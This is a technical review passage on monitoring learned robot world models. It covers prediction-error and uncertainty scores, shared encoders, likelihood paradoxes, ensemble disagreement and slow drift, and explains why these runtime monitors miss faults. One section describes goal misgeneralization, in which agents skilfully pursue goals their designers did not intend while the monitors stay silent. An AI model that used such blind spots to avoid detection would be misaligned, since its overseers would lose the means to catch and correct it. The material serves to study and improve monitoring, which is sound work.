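In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a two-armed robot plugged and unplugged cables in a data center. A world model trained on recordings of normal work was used to score new recordings. The most common failure was a dropped cable. Flagging failures by the model's prediction error caught 87.5% of them and correctly passed 88.3% of normal runs. Flagging them by the model's uncertainty, measured as the average spread of its forecasts, caught 95.1% and passed 87.9%. Ward and colleagues suggest that a forecast can match the outcome by chance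 even in unfamiliar conditions, while a wide spread is less likely to occur by chance.

The test set contained only seven normal runs and nine failures, so each failure counts for 11 percentage points and the difference between the two scores could easily be due to chance. A technician steered the robot remotely, so the experiment did not test whether the monitor can catch the errors of a learned policy.

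Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, ran a larger test with learned policies. It covered 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones across four tasks, two in simulation and two on a real surgical robot. The 20 kinds of failure included a dropped needle, blood on the lens and a frozen camera image. Plain prediction error detected only 19.7% of the failures with a camera on the robot's wrist and 23.4% with a fixed camera. Even when the researchers chose the limits afterwards to allow 5% false alarms in each task, it detected no more than about 31%.

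Their own score, from the same world model, caught 95.6% of failures using the wrist camera, with false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs and an average delay of 0.98 seconds. The world model learns to turn random noise into plausible outcomes, given the recent images and the robot's commands. To score a real outcome, the monitor runs this process backwards to find the noise that would have produced it. If the outcome is implausible, that noise has an extreme value rather than an ordinary one.

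The improvement probably comes from allowing for more than one normal outcome. Suppose a needle normally comes to rest 5 millimetres to the left or right of a mark, equally often. A single forecast halfway between the two positions is wrong by 5 millimetres in every normal run, but has no error in an abnormal run where the needle lands on the mark. A score based on all the plausible outcomes avoids this mistake. The camera position also mattered, since the same score caught only 46.2% of failures through the fixed camera.

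Huang and colleagues also tested a version of Ward's uncertainty score, and it caught only 4.1% of failures using the wrist camera. This was not an exact repetition, because they estimated the spread from 16 sampled outcomes, while Ward's network produced it directly. Still, the score is not yet dependable for detecting failures, since it came first in one experiment and close to last in another.

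Methods disagree on whether uncertainty should raise or lower the anomaly score. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) divides the prediction error by the spread the model predicts, much as the Kalman filter's test divides by the expected variance. An error of 2 counts as 4 if the predicted spread is 0.5, but as 1 if the spread is 2. This reduces false alarms when a situation is hard to predict. But if unfamiliar conditions make the model less certain, it also lowers the score in the conditions that Ward's method would flag. AWARE also uses a second score to check whether its estimate of the robot's dynamics has moved away from the estimate in normal reference runs.

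A detector can also use a world model's forecasts without calculating a residual. In *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a separate network is trained on past successes and failures to recognize which series of predicted latent states lead to failure. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed, was 0.94, 0.80 and 0.78 on three sets of simulated household and tabletop tasks. The lowest score came from the longest tasks, which averaged more than 8,500 steps. On real robots, a version that judged each moment separately scored close to chance, while versions that followed the whole sequence did much better. Unlike residual-based detection, this method needs examples of failure, and it may miss kinds of failure that those examples don't include.

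*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) uses surprise to reject unreliable sensor inputs. The method kept agents working under several kinds of sensor corruption in the driving simulator CARLA and the robot simulator Safety Gymnasium. It treats a surprising input as a bad one, which is right for a failing camera, but a working camera could give an equally surprising image of a real obstacle.

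### Videos of impossible events

To test whether a video model's prediction error is higher for impossible events, researchers borrow a method from developmental psychology. Psychologists show babies a possible event and an impossible one, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and record which they look at longer. With video models, researchers measure prediction error instead of looking time.

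In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, a model from Meta that predicts missing parts of a video in latent space. They paired physically possible videos with impossible ones and checked whether the impossible one produced the larger prediction error. It did in 98% of pairs from the IntPhys benchmark, but in only 66% and 62% on two others, where chance is 50%. A model that predicts pixels did barely better than untrained networks. These are best-case figures, because Garrido and colleagues chose how much of the video each model saw to maximize its score.

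V-JEPA scored far below 98% on more realistic scenes. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses detailed surroundings, moving cameras and objects that pass out of sight. Its videos come in sets of four, so that the same motion is possible in one setting and impossible in another. For example, a ball can roll straight along an empty path but not through a brick. V-JEPA scored 53.75% on the main set and its successor, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5%, while people scored 96.4%. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), classifiers trained on the internal states of newer video models reached only about 55% to 68%, so a better way of calculating surprise may not be enough.

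The forecasts are often wrong. *The Flip Test* (2026) gives video generators pairs of almost identical starting images that should lead to opposite outcomes. On simulated scenes, no model got both outcomes right in more than 5.3% of pairs, while random guessing would get both right in 25%.

A deployed agent's task is also harder than these paired tests, because the agent sees only one version of events and has to judge a single error against a limit. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested this with simulated videos of a ball dropping toward either a solid platform or an opening. In each case the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling.

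| | Solid platform | Opening |
|---|---|---|
| Ball stops | Possible; higher error | Impossible; higher error |
| Ball keeps falling | Impossible; lower error | Possible; lower error |

V-JEPA 2's average error was higher whenever the ball stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. With a single error threshold set on separate videos, the test had a balanced accuracy of 53.9% and wrongly flagged about 69% of the physically possible events, including every landing on the platform.

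Appearance also affected the error. In a simulated block-pushing task, Hristov and colleagues found that a change of color raised one model's error about 16 times as much as giving it the wrong action. In another set of videos, shifting the colors throughout the clip lowered the error. A runtime check based on this error could therefore flag a repainted wall but miss a wheel that no longer responds.

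Averaging the error over a whole video can also hide where the error came from. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) marked where and when each violation became visible. For an early version of a model trained on video from cameras worn by babies, the error over the whole picture and the error at the marked place led to different answers on 28.7% of 150 pairs. In 19 pairs, only the whole-picture error gave the right answer, so the difference that decided it came from somewhere other than the violation.

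Training can change which events produce the most prediction error. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) trains a world model on different futures from the same situation, so that it learns what each action does. The test compares the model's error when an object jumps to another place, which no action could cause, with its error when an object only changes color. In a simple navigation task, the jump produced 7.5 times as much error as the color change, compared with 1.3 times for an existing model. The advantage was smaller in two tasks that involved moving objects, where the ratios were 3.4 against 2.5 and 3.0 against 1.9.

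## Why a learned predictor lacks a trusted reference

In the tests of world models, a large prediction error sometimes meant that the world had changed, but it could also mean only that an object had a new color or a ball had landed where it should. Better scores and thresholds can remove some of these mistakes. A harder problem is that a residual compares a prediction with an observation, and in a learned system there may be no good reason to trust either.

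1. A mismatch locates a fault only if one side is known to be right, or if the two sides fail independently and someone knows how often each fails.
2. Bodies and engineered machines have something outside the comparison to rely on. The inner ear does not learn from the brain's predictions, gravity stays constant, and an engineer's equations come from physics.
3. A world model learns from data that the agent's own policy gathered. Its forecasts also often share an encoder, the network that compresses an image into a short code, with the observations on the other side of the comparison.
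4. Agreement therefore does not show that the agent is right, and disagreement does not show which side is wrong.

Comparing two sources with independent errors is useful even when neither is fully reliable. Suppose the delivery robot's world model is wrong in 5% of checks and its camera in 0.5%, independently. When they disagree, the world model is at fault about 91% of the time, because it fails more often. When they agree, both are wrong in fewer than 1 in 3,700 cases. If a shared flaw also makes both wrong in the same way in 1% of checks, about 1% of agreements are false, roughly 40 times as many as before, and the residual can't be used to detect them.

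The next table applies this to the robot. In each case, the robot has commanded a speed of 1 metre per second and the world model predicts that speed.

| What is happening | World model | Observation | True speed | Predicted | Observed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry paving, clean lens | Right | Right | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Wheels slip on wet leaves | Wrong | Right | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
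| Mud distorts the camera's speed estimate | Right | Wrong | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Wheels slip, but the encoder gives wet leaves the same code as dry paving at full speed | Wrong | Wrong | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The check receives only the predicted and observed speeds, so it cannot distinguish a slip from a muddy lens. It also receives the same numbers during normal driving as during a slip that the encoder masks, so no limit could separate the two cases.

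### Learning is not the difference

The brain's predictor is learned too, so learning alone does not explain the problem. Cullen's monkeys relearned what to expect from a turn of the head within about 50 movements. The inner ear can also mislead, as pilots' illusions show. But the brain's expectations do not alter the signal from the inner ear, because the brain cancels the expected part only after the nerve fibers have carried that signal. In Oman's equations, an error in the internal model changes the expected input â without changing the sensory input a.

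A reference channel is a source of information whose correctness does not depend on the thing it checks. To be useful, it must also respond to the fault in question. The semicircular canals of the inner ear do not depend on a pilot's expectations, but they stop responding during a long banked turn, so they cannot reveal that those expectations are wrong. An attitude instrument can, because it continues to show the bank angle.

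A robot's camera is independent of its world model, much as the inner ear is independent of the brain's predictions. Domberg and Schildbach keep much of this independence by comparing predictions with raw sensor readings. Raw images are harder to compare because a slight dimming can change the pixel values more than a small obstacle does. Many monitors therefore encode the image first, measure the distance between codes and apply a limit, but training may have shaped the encoder, the distance measure and the limit.

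### One encoder on both sides

The Dreamer world models show how closely the two sides can be connected. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, train DreamerV3 partly by reducing two quantities:

dynamics loss = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

representation loss = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

Here p is the forecast and q is the updated estimate. The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, marks the side that training holds fixed while it adjusts the other. The dynamics loss therefore moves the forecast toward the estimate. The representation loss, with a tenth of the weight, moves the estimate toward the forecast, so that the codes "become more predictable". In a person, this would be like the inner ear gradually changing its signals to match what the brain expects.

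Training could arrive at codes that are trivial to predict because they contain too little about the input. Hafner and colleagues guard against this in two ways. A third loss requires the code to hold enough information to reconstruct the image and predict the reward. The max(1, …) in both formulas also stops training from pushing the surprise lower once it falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits).

The limit that Zollicoffer and colleagues derive for their alarm is not an outside check either, because the same network produces every estimate that goes into it. If the network's encoder discards the visual difference between slipping and gripping, that difference will not affect the surprise or the limit.

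Some newer world models predict only the next code, without reconstructing images. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) points out that in the extreme case, where every observation receives the same code c, a predictor that always outputs c is perfectly accurate but has learned nothing useful. The residual is c − c = 0 on dry paving, on wet leaves and at the edge of a canal. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) explains that this collapse can happen when the encoder and the predictor train together, because a constant code makes prediction easy.

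Designers prevent complete collapse by adding penalties or extra networks. According to *AVL-JEPA* (2026), most of these methods protect overall statistics of the codes, such as their variance, but may still lose information about causes and dynamics. For example, an encoder for the delivery robot could preserve kerbs, pedestrians and shop fronts in detail but drop the faint cues that the wheels are slipping.

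Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, demonstrated a loss of this kind in small simulated worlds. In one, a hard push could permanently tip over a cup, and three standard methods of preventing collapse all mixed the codes of tipped cups with those of upright ones. Hu then replaced the learned forecasts with exactly correct ones to test whether bad prediction caused the agents' failures. With two of the encoders, agents still failed to reach the most distant goals in 54% and 46% of trials. They almost never failed with an encoder trained separately from the predictor to reflect which states follow which.

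Hu's experiment measured planning rather than alarms and used images only 32 pixels across, but it shows that even a perfect predictor cannot compensate for an encoding that places safe and disastrous outcomes close together. A monitor using the same distances might produce only a small residual if a cup tipped over instead of sliding. Training the encoder separately also lets researchers trace a failure to the encoder or the predictor, although Hu's encoder still learned from the agent's own recorded experience.

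A shared encoder doesn't always hide a change. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder and predictor together in *LeWorldModel* and report that the model's surprise reliably detected physically implausible events. Their method was also one of those that mixed up the cups in Hu's test. The same kind of model can therefore detect some changes well and miss others almost entirely, and a residual of zero doesn't show which kind of change has occurred.

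### Unfamiliar images that seem likely

Instead of forecasting, a monitor could measure how probable the current image is under a generative model, a network that learns the probability distribution of its training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that these models can score unfamiliar images higher than familiar ones, the reverse of the expected order.

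A generative model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images. The measure was bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode each of the 3,072 values that make up an image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images needed 3.46 bits per value and house numbers only 2.39, an average difference of about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of generative model made the same error, but a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

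*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images get the highest likelihoods and complex ones the lowest. A formula that Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use shows why this can happen even when a model fits its training data well:

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

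Here p is the model, P is the distribution of familiar data and Q is that of unfamiliar data. The left side is how much higher the log-likelihood of familiar data is, on average, than that of unfamiliar data. It must be positive for a detector to work. H is entropy, a measure of how varied the data are. If the unfamiliar data are much less varied than the familiar data, the last two terms can make the sum negative. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) similarly notes that the failure is most common when the new data are simpler than the training set.

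For example, suppose the familiar data are sequences of 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and the model matches their distribution perfectly, so KL(P‖p) is zero. Suppose the unfamiliar data consist of a single sequence, 1,000 heads in a row. Then H(P) is 971 bits, H(Q) is zero and KL(Q‖p) is 737 bits, so the sum is 737 − 971 = −234 bits. The model correctly gives the all-heads sequence a higher probability than a typical familiar sequence, even though nobody would expect this coin to land heads 1,000 times in a row.

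This suggests raising an alarm when the likelihood is unusually high as well as when it is unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes such a test. In the coin example, familiar sequences need 971 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 9, so the test would easily flag a sequence that needs only 737.

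*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) raises a more basic objection, that a probability density depends on how the data is represented. Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to travel at any speed from 0 to 1 metre per second. The density is then 1 at every speed, and no speed looks unusual. If the monitor records the square of the speed instead, the density is 5 when the vehicle travels at 0.1 metres per second and 0.5 when it travels at 1 metre per second. The higher speed now looks ten times less likely than the lower one, although the vehicle's behaviour hasn't changed. A learned encoder likewise determines how every image is represented, so it can change which images look unusual.

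Detection has improved, but unevenly. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) runs modern generative models backwards from image to noise, much as Huang and colleagues did with their surgical robot's world model. It then tests whether the noise looks like independent draws from a normal distribution. The table gives the AUC for this test, the raw likelihood and the two-sided typicality test.

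| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Raw likelihood | Typicality | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

The noise test does much better than raw likelihood where raw likelihood fails worst, but it still separates faces from CIFAR-10 images poorly. It also mistakes some familiar images with large plain backgrounds for unfamiliar ones. Bomatter and colleagues warn that such comparisons can be misleading. One earlier detector scored 0.999 at separating CIFAR-10 images from faces when its developers enlarged the smaller images, apparently because it detected the resulting blur. It scored 0.502 when they shrank the larger images instead.

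Kim and Yoon's different remedy is to add noise to each image before scoring it, with more noise for images that are less similar to stored training images. A separately trained network measures the similarity. The method worked about as well when the generative model, whose likelihood served as the score, received only the noise and no image. The information about what was familiar therefore came from the separate network, not the generative model.

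These experiments test single images, but a world model also uses recent history, so a sudden change can contradict its forecast even if the new image is simple. A monitor that scored each image separately might still rate a lens evenly covered in mud as more normal than a busy street.

### The noisy television

Some observations remain surprising however much a model learns. Researchers noticed this with curious agents, which are rewarded for encountering things they predict badly. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested whether such agents could find their way through a maze, then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. Each change produced a new prediction error, and therefore a new reward. Learning slowed drastically, although the agents sometimes solved the maze eventually.

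*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains the failure as a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty that both contribute to prediction error. More experience can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, but it can't remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world or the sensors.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) measured the effect in a grid world. In half of the cells, every visit produced 200 new random values, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best possible forecast is 0.5 for every value, which is always wrong by 0.5, so no training can reduce the total error below √(200 × 0.5²), or about 7.07. After 35,000 steps, an agent that sought out raw prediction error still had an average error of 7.11 in the other half, where a model could have learned to predict every observation.

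A runtime check has the same problem as a curious agent. The residual may be large every time the delivery robot passes a fountain or a flickering sign, even though nothing is wrong and there is nothing left to learn. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Schmidhuber proposed the first remedy in 1991, which was to reward errors that shrink with practice. That works during training, but not for a deployed world model that has stopped learning, because its errors no longer shrink with practice.

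### Several predictors with the same mistake

Another way to separate ignorance from randomness is to train several networks on the same forecast and measure how much they disagree. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, calculate

u = H(average of the forecasts) − average of H(each forecast)

where H again measures spread. In front of the noisy television, every network should forecast the same wide range of outcomes, so the two terms match and u is close to zero. In an unfamiliar place the networks may forecast different outcomes, which makes the combined forecast wider than any single one and raises u.

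The method depends on the networks making different mistakes, but training on the same data can lead them to make the same one, much as water froze two of an airliner's sensors at once. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested this with a simulated car and a patch of ground on which it moved 1.5 times as fast as usual. A DreamerV3 world model was trained on 1,500 runs without the patch, and the disagreement score, u, stayed low even where the car was slipping. If every network forecasts a movement of 1.0 metre with the same small spread, u is zero even though the car moves 1.5 metres.

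Another method in the comparison checked a learned safety estimate against the target used to train it. Cao and Bansal point out that passing this check may show only that the estimate is consistent with the wrong world model. The car hit an obstacle under both methods. Cao and Bansal's own method measured the distance between the predicted state and the state encoded from the current image. This residual rose as soon as the car entered the patch, and the controller steered away in time.

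That result counts against a strong version of the independence argument. The encoder was part of the world model and took the forecast as an input, yet the comparison still worked. The car's position was plain in the image, and the encoder evidently preserved it. A new observation brings in outside information that a second learned predictor does not, and this can be enough to detect changes that survive the encoding. It is not enough to isolate the cause, because a faulty camera could have produced the same residual, and the controller would have become cautious in either case.

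### What the policy never explored

An agent's policy determines where the agent goes and therefore which data its world model learns from. For their FakeGoal test, Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal in a small grid world. During training, the agent had always walked from the left, through a door, to the goal on the right. In the test, the first alarm came most often at the open door, which set off an alarm when the agent saw its back, rather than at the goal. When only contact with the fake goal counted as novel, accuracy was 0.49 for the latent detector, 0.46 for the pixel detector and 0.21 for the ensemble.

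Zollicoffer and colleagues then trained an agent from both sides of the door, and the latent detector's accuracy rose to 0.91. The method of calculating surprise was the same, but the agent had gathered different data. They call the original alarms technically correct, since the agent had not learned about those views. They showed this improvement in one simple environment where they already knew which view was missing, and nobody can prepare this way for a situation they have not thought of.

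How an agent explores also affects how useful its world model is. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, gave agents 24 different motives for exploring, such as seeking surprise or visiting rare states, and used the resulting world models to train agents for tasks. In a survival game with image input, the best combination reached 51% of the performance of an agent trained on the task itself. Many of the other motives were no better than random exploration.

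Domberg and Schildbach see an advantage in the policy and world model learning from the same data. They assume that a noticeable prediction error therefore coincides with a situation the policy does not know well enough to handle. This is a reasonable way to interpret an alarm, but it is less useful for interpreting the absence of one, because a gap in the data does not always produce an error that a monitor can measure beforehand.

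World models often produce familiar-looking forecasts from unfamiliar inputs. Seo and colleagues show this with a simulated car whose training data did not include one of the dangerous areas. When the world model predicted a drive into that area, the forecast moved the car instantly to a safe place elsewhere. A check on the forecast state alone would not have caught the error, and a real observation could have contradicted the forecast only after the car had driven in. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) adds that a safety policy trained inside a world model can exploit such errors, and may come to favor actions that look safe only because the model has too little data about them.

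### Accurate predictions and the wrong goal

Even a perfect predictor with a perfect reference would leave one kind of failure undetected. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that keep their skills in a new situation but use them to pursue a goal their designers did not intend. This can happen even when the designers rewarded exactly the right behavior in training, because two goals may lead to the same actions during training.

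In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit colored spheres in a certain order. During training, it learned to follow an expert that always took the correct route. The experimenters then replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong route. The agent followed the partner just as skilfully around the obstacles and kept losing points, although its observations included the negative reward. When the experimenters instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map. Shah and colleagues classify getting stuck as a capability failure and following the wrong partner as a goal failure.

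A monitor that also predicted rewards might detect the wrong partner at first, because following had always earned points before. Domberg and Schildbach track reward prediction errors alongside the sensor readings. But this method requires someone to keep scoring the agent correctly after deployment, and the score would then be the reference. The error would also disappear once the predictor learned that following this partner loses points, even if the agent kept following.

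Another example would surprise a predictor less. An agent earned points for collecting apples and lost them when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. A grid without monsters might be unfamiliar to a world model trained on the same short episodes, but the rules of the world had not changed, so a better world model would predict correctly while the agent still collected shields. Training with episodes of 100 steps fixed the problem because the agent then experienced times without monsters.

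The experiments by Keller and colleagues show that a world model determines little about an agent's goals. They used a single model of a simulated two-legged walker to train separate policies for standing, walking and running. The body and physics stayed the same, and only the rewards differed. A forecast of what will happen if the left leg pushes off can be equally accurate whether the designer wanted the walker to run or to stand still. Seasickness is limited in the same way, because a sailor's nausea does not depend on whether the ship is heading for the right port.

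Suppose every customer in the delivery robot's training happened to have a red front door, and the policy learned to stop at red doors. On a street where the customer's door is blue, the robot drives to a neighbor's red one. Its wheels and camera work properly and each image matches its forecast, so the residual is still zero when the robot leaves the parcel at the wrong house.

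## Slow change, adaptation and late warnings

A fault can also leave the residual small because the world model keeps learning after deployment. This learning lets an agent adjust to new tyres or a new season, but the model can learn a fault in the same way. The risk is greatest with drift, a gradual change in the sensors or the environment.

### How learning hides a growing fault

Suppose a robot drives along a straight path, so its true heading stays at zero, while its compass drifts by d degrees per reading. A simple predictor forecasts the next reading, p, and then moves its forecast a fraction r of the way toward the actual reading, x:

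new p = p + r(x − p)

Here r is the learning rate. At each step the drift adds d to the residual e = x − p, and learning removes re:

new e = e + d − re

The residual stops changing when learning removes exactly as much as the drift adds. Then re = d, so

e = d/r

With d = 0.04 and r = 0.05, the residual settles at 0.8 degrees, so an alarm set at 1 degree never sounds, although the compass is wrong by 40 degrees after 1,000 readings. A frozen copy of the predictor, which stopped learning before the drift began, still forecasts zero, so its residual reaches 1 degree at reading 25.

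| Readings since the drift began | Compass error | Residual while learning | Residual of frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 0.80 | 40 |

With a learning predictor, the alarm depends on how fast the compass drifts, not on its total error. It sounds only if the drift per reading, d, is greater than r times the limit, which comes to 0.05 degrees here. If the compass drifts by 0.06 degrees per reading, the residual rises toward 1.2 degrees and passes the limit after 35 readings.

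A cumulative sum test, which adds up small residuals, could detect the lasting residual of 0.8 degrees. If the noise has a standard deviation of a third of a degree and the test uses the common allowance of half a standard deviation, the total grows steadily whenever the residual settles above about 0.17 degrees. This lowers the critical drift rate from 0.05 to about 0.008 degrees per reading, but slower drift can still go undetected.

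Slower learning also helps, but it makes alarms last longer after harmless changes. With r = 0.01, the original drift sets off the alarm after 29 readings. But if someone remounts the compass and shifts it by a harmless 5 degrees, the alarm lasts for 161 readings instead of 32.

Repairing the fault causes a false alarm. If a technician corrects the compass after 1,000 readings, it returns to zero while the predictor still outputs about 39. The alarm then sounds for the next 72 readings, even though the compass is now correct.

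### Robots and tests that adapt

In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) let a DreamerV3 world model and its policy resume learning after deployment. Retraining starts when the average error in the predicted observations or rewards moves more than three standard deviations from its rolling mean. In one simulation, they cut the speed of the motors in a four-legged robot's right hind leg to a third. The robot tripped and sometimes fell, but after about four minutes of retraining it walked steadily again. The world model's training error for the robot's dynamics ended lower than before the damage, even though the motors were still slow, so someone who checked only the current error would have thought the robot was undamaged.

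A limit based on a rolling mean can also rise along with a drifting error. If the error rises at a constant rate, once the rise fills the window, the newest value is at most about 1.7 standard deviations above the window's mean. A steady rise can therefore trigger a three-standard-deviation alarm only near its start, however far it continues. Domberg and Schildbach tested sudden changes, which such a rule catches more easily.

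Statistical tests that compare new data with a growing record have a similar weakness. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) discusses tests that rank each new score among all earlier ones. After a change, the new scores join the record and make later ones look typical, an effect known as test-time contamination. Suppose the record holds 100 normal scores when a fault starts to raise every new score above them. The first faulty score ranks above the whole record, but once 100 faulty scores have joined, the next one ranks above only 75% of it on average. If the record had started with 1,000 normal scores, that next score would still rank above about 95%. Early changes are therefore the hardest to detect, as *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) also points out. Both papers avoid the contamination by comparing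 new data with a fixed sample.

*WATCH* (2025) proposes a monitor that adapts to mild shifts in the inputs but raises an alarm for harmful ones. To detect slow drift, such a monitor would have to evaluate the total change since deployment, because each step on its own is mild.

### Habituation and after-effects in people

People also stop reacting to changes that last. In *Seasickness among Icelandic seamen*, 87.8% of those surveyed had been seasick, most often after a long time on land or on a first voyage. Land sickness follows the return from sea to land.

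Astronauts go through the same cycle. According to *Reducing motion sickness during simulated astronaut post-spaceflight water landings*, an estimated 60–80% get sick on entering weightlessness, with the worst symptoms in the first 72 hours. Once the brain has learned to expect weightlessness, normal gravity causes the conflict on return to Earth, much as the repaired compass sets off the alarm. This sickness is dangerous after a landing at sea because the crew might have to leave a damaged capsule in rough water.

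A few people still feel as if they are moving long after a journey. *Toward personalized medicine for mal de débarquement syndrome* describes the long-held view that their brains adapted to motion and then failed to readapt to stable ground, though the cause remains unclear.

Yue, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Time-course profiling of behavioral phenotypes and Ywhah/ERK signaling expression*, studied habituation in eight mice rotated back and forth for five minutes a day. The rotation stayed the same, but a sickness index fell from 3.0 on day 2 to 1.4 on day 8. In five minutes of free movement after each session, the mice covered an average of 37 centimetres on the first day and almost 11 metres late in training. Yue and colleagues describe habituation as a recalibration of the brain's predictions. The improvement could also reflect a weaker response to the motion itself, since the eye movements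 evoked by the rotation slowed from 13.7 to 7.4 degrees per second by day 11.

People can adapt at a similar pace. In *The effect of artificial gravity*, three of four volunteers who exercised on a centrifuge became motion sick on the first day and had to stop early. All four completed the session on day 4, and none had symptoms in the second week.

Sickness can stay low throughout if the motion changes slowly enough. Tilting the head while spinning produces an illusion of tumbling, which is stronger at higher speeds. *Improved feasibility of astronaut short-radius artificial gravity* (Bretl and Clark, 2020) reports that earlier studies starting at 23 revolutions per minute or more lost about 25–35% of their participants to motion sickness. Another study raised the speed from 14 to 23 to 30 revolutions per minute on successive days and lost 14%.

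Bretl and Clark instead raised the speed by one revolution per minute only when a person no longer felt the illusion. Over 10 to 50 sessions, the average speed at which their 11 participants felt no illusion rose from 1.4 to about 26 revolutions per minute. Sickness averaged 0.92 on a scale of 0 to 20, and nobody dropped out because of it. In the compass example, this would mean keeping the drift slow enough for each person to adapt to it. Participants' learning rates varied more than tenfold, from 0.26 to 2.91 revolutions per minute per session, so no single schedule would have suited everyone.

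The brain also corrects errors that people do not notice. Kim, Darley and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating the behavioral and computational features of implicit motor learning*, asked 16 people to reach for a target using a cursor, and rotated the cursor's path by a small angle on some reaches. A rotation of 1 degree changed the next reach, but people could not reliably report rotations smaller than about 4 degrees. For rotations of up to 6 degrees, the next reach corrected about 40% of the error. Kim and colleagues did not test steadily growing rotations, but if people corrected those at the same rate, they might never notice a rotation that grew by less than about 1.5 degrees per reach.

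Whether adaptation is desirable depends on what has changed. A sailor adapts to real, mostly harmless motion, while the compass predictor adapts to false readings. The mismatch shrinks in both cases, so a small residual doesn't show which has happened.

### Drift with a frozen world model

A frozen world model can still miss drift or detect it too late, even though it does not learn the fault. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, tested this with four simulated robots. Hong trained a policy for each robot, then trained a world model on recordings of that policy running. The world models did not learn during the tests, so the d/r result cannot explain what they missed.

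Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a steadily growing error to the robot's velocity readings, at one of 16 rates from 0.0001 to 0.5 per step. Three families of detectors monitored the squared prediction error:

- The Doubt Index smooths the error and raises an alarm when it stays far above its earlier average for a set number of steps.
- The variance detector looks for unusually large fluctuations within 50 steps.
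- The percentile detector looks for errors above the 95th or 99th percentile of normal errors.

Hong ran 80 episodes for each combination of robot, detector setting and drift rate. As the drift rate increased, the share of episodes with an alarm rose steeply from near zero to near 100%. The ranges in the table show how the threshold drift rate varied with the Doubt Index settings.

| Robot | Normal squared error | Threshold drift rate per step |
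|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 |
| Walker2d (two-legged walker) | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 |

An accurate world model did not guarantee early detection. Hopper's model had the smallest normal error but the highest threshold drift rate. The effect of the detector's settings also differed between robots. In Hong's fitted formulas, doubling the number of standard deviations needed for an alarm raises the threshold drift rate about 2.5 times for Ant and about 1.3 times for HalfCheetah. A single formula for all four robots explained less than half of the variation.

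Hong also compared world models with 128, 512 and 1,024 units per hidden layer. The largest model reduced HalfCheetah's normal error from 0.254 to 0.145, but the threshold hardly changed. Hong attributes this to the Doubt Index measuring errors relative to their normal variation, which also shrinks in a better model. This explanation holds only if the extra error from the drift shrinks in proportion. If the extra error stayed the same size, it would be larger relative to the normal variation, and the threshold would fall.

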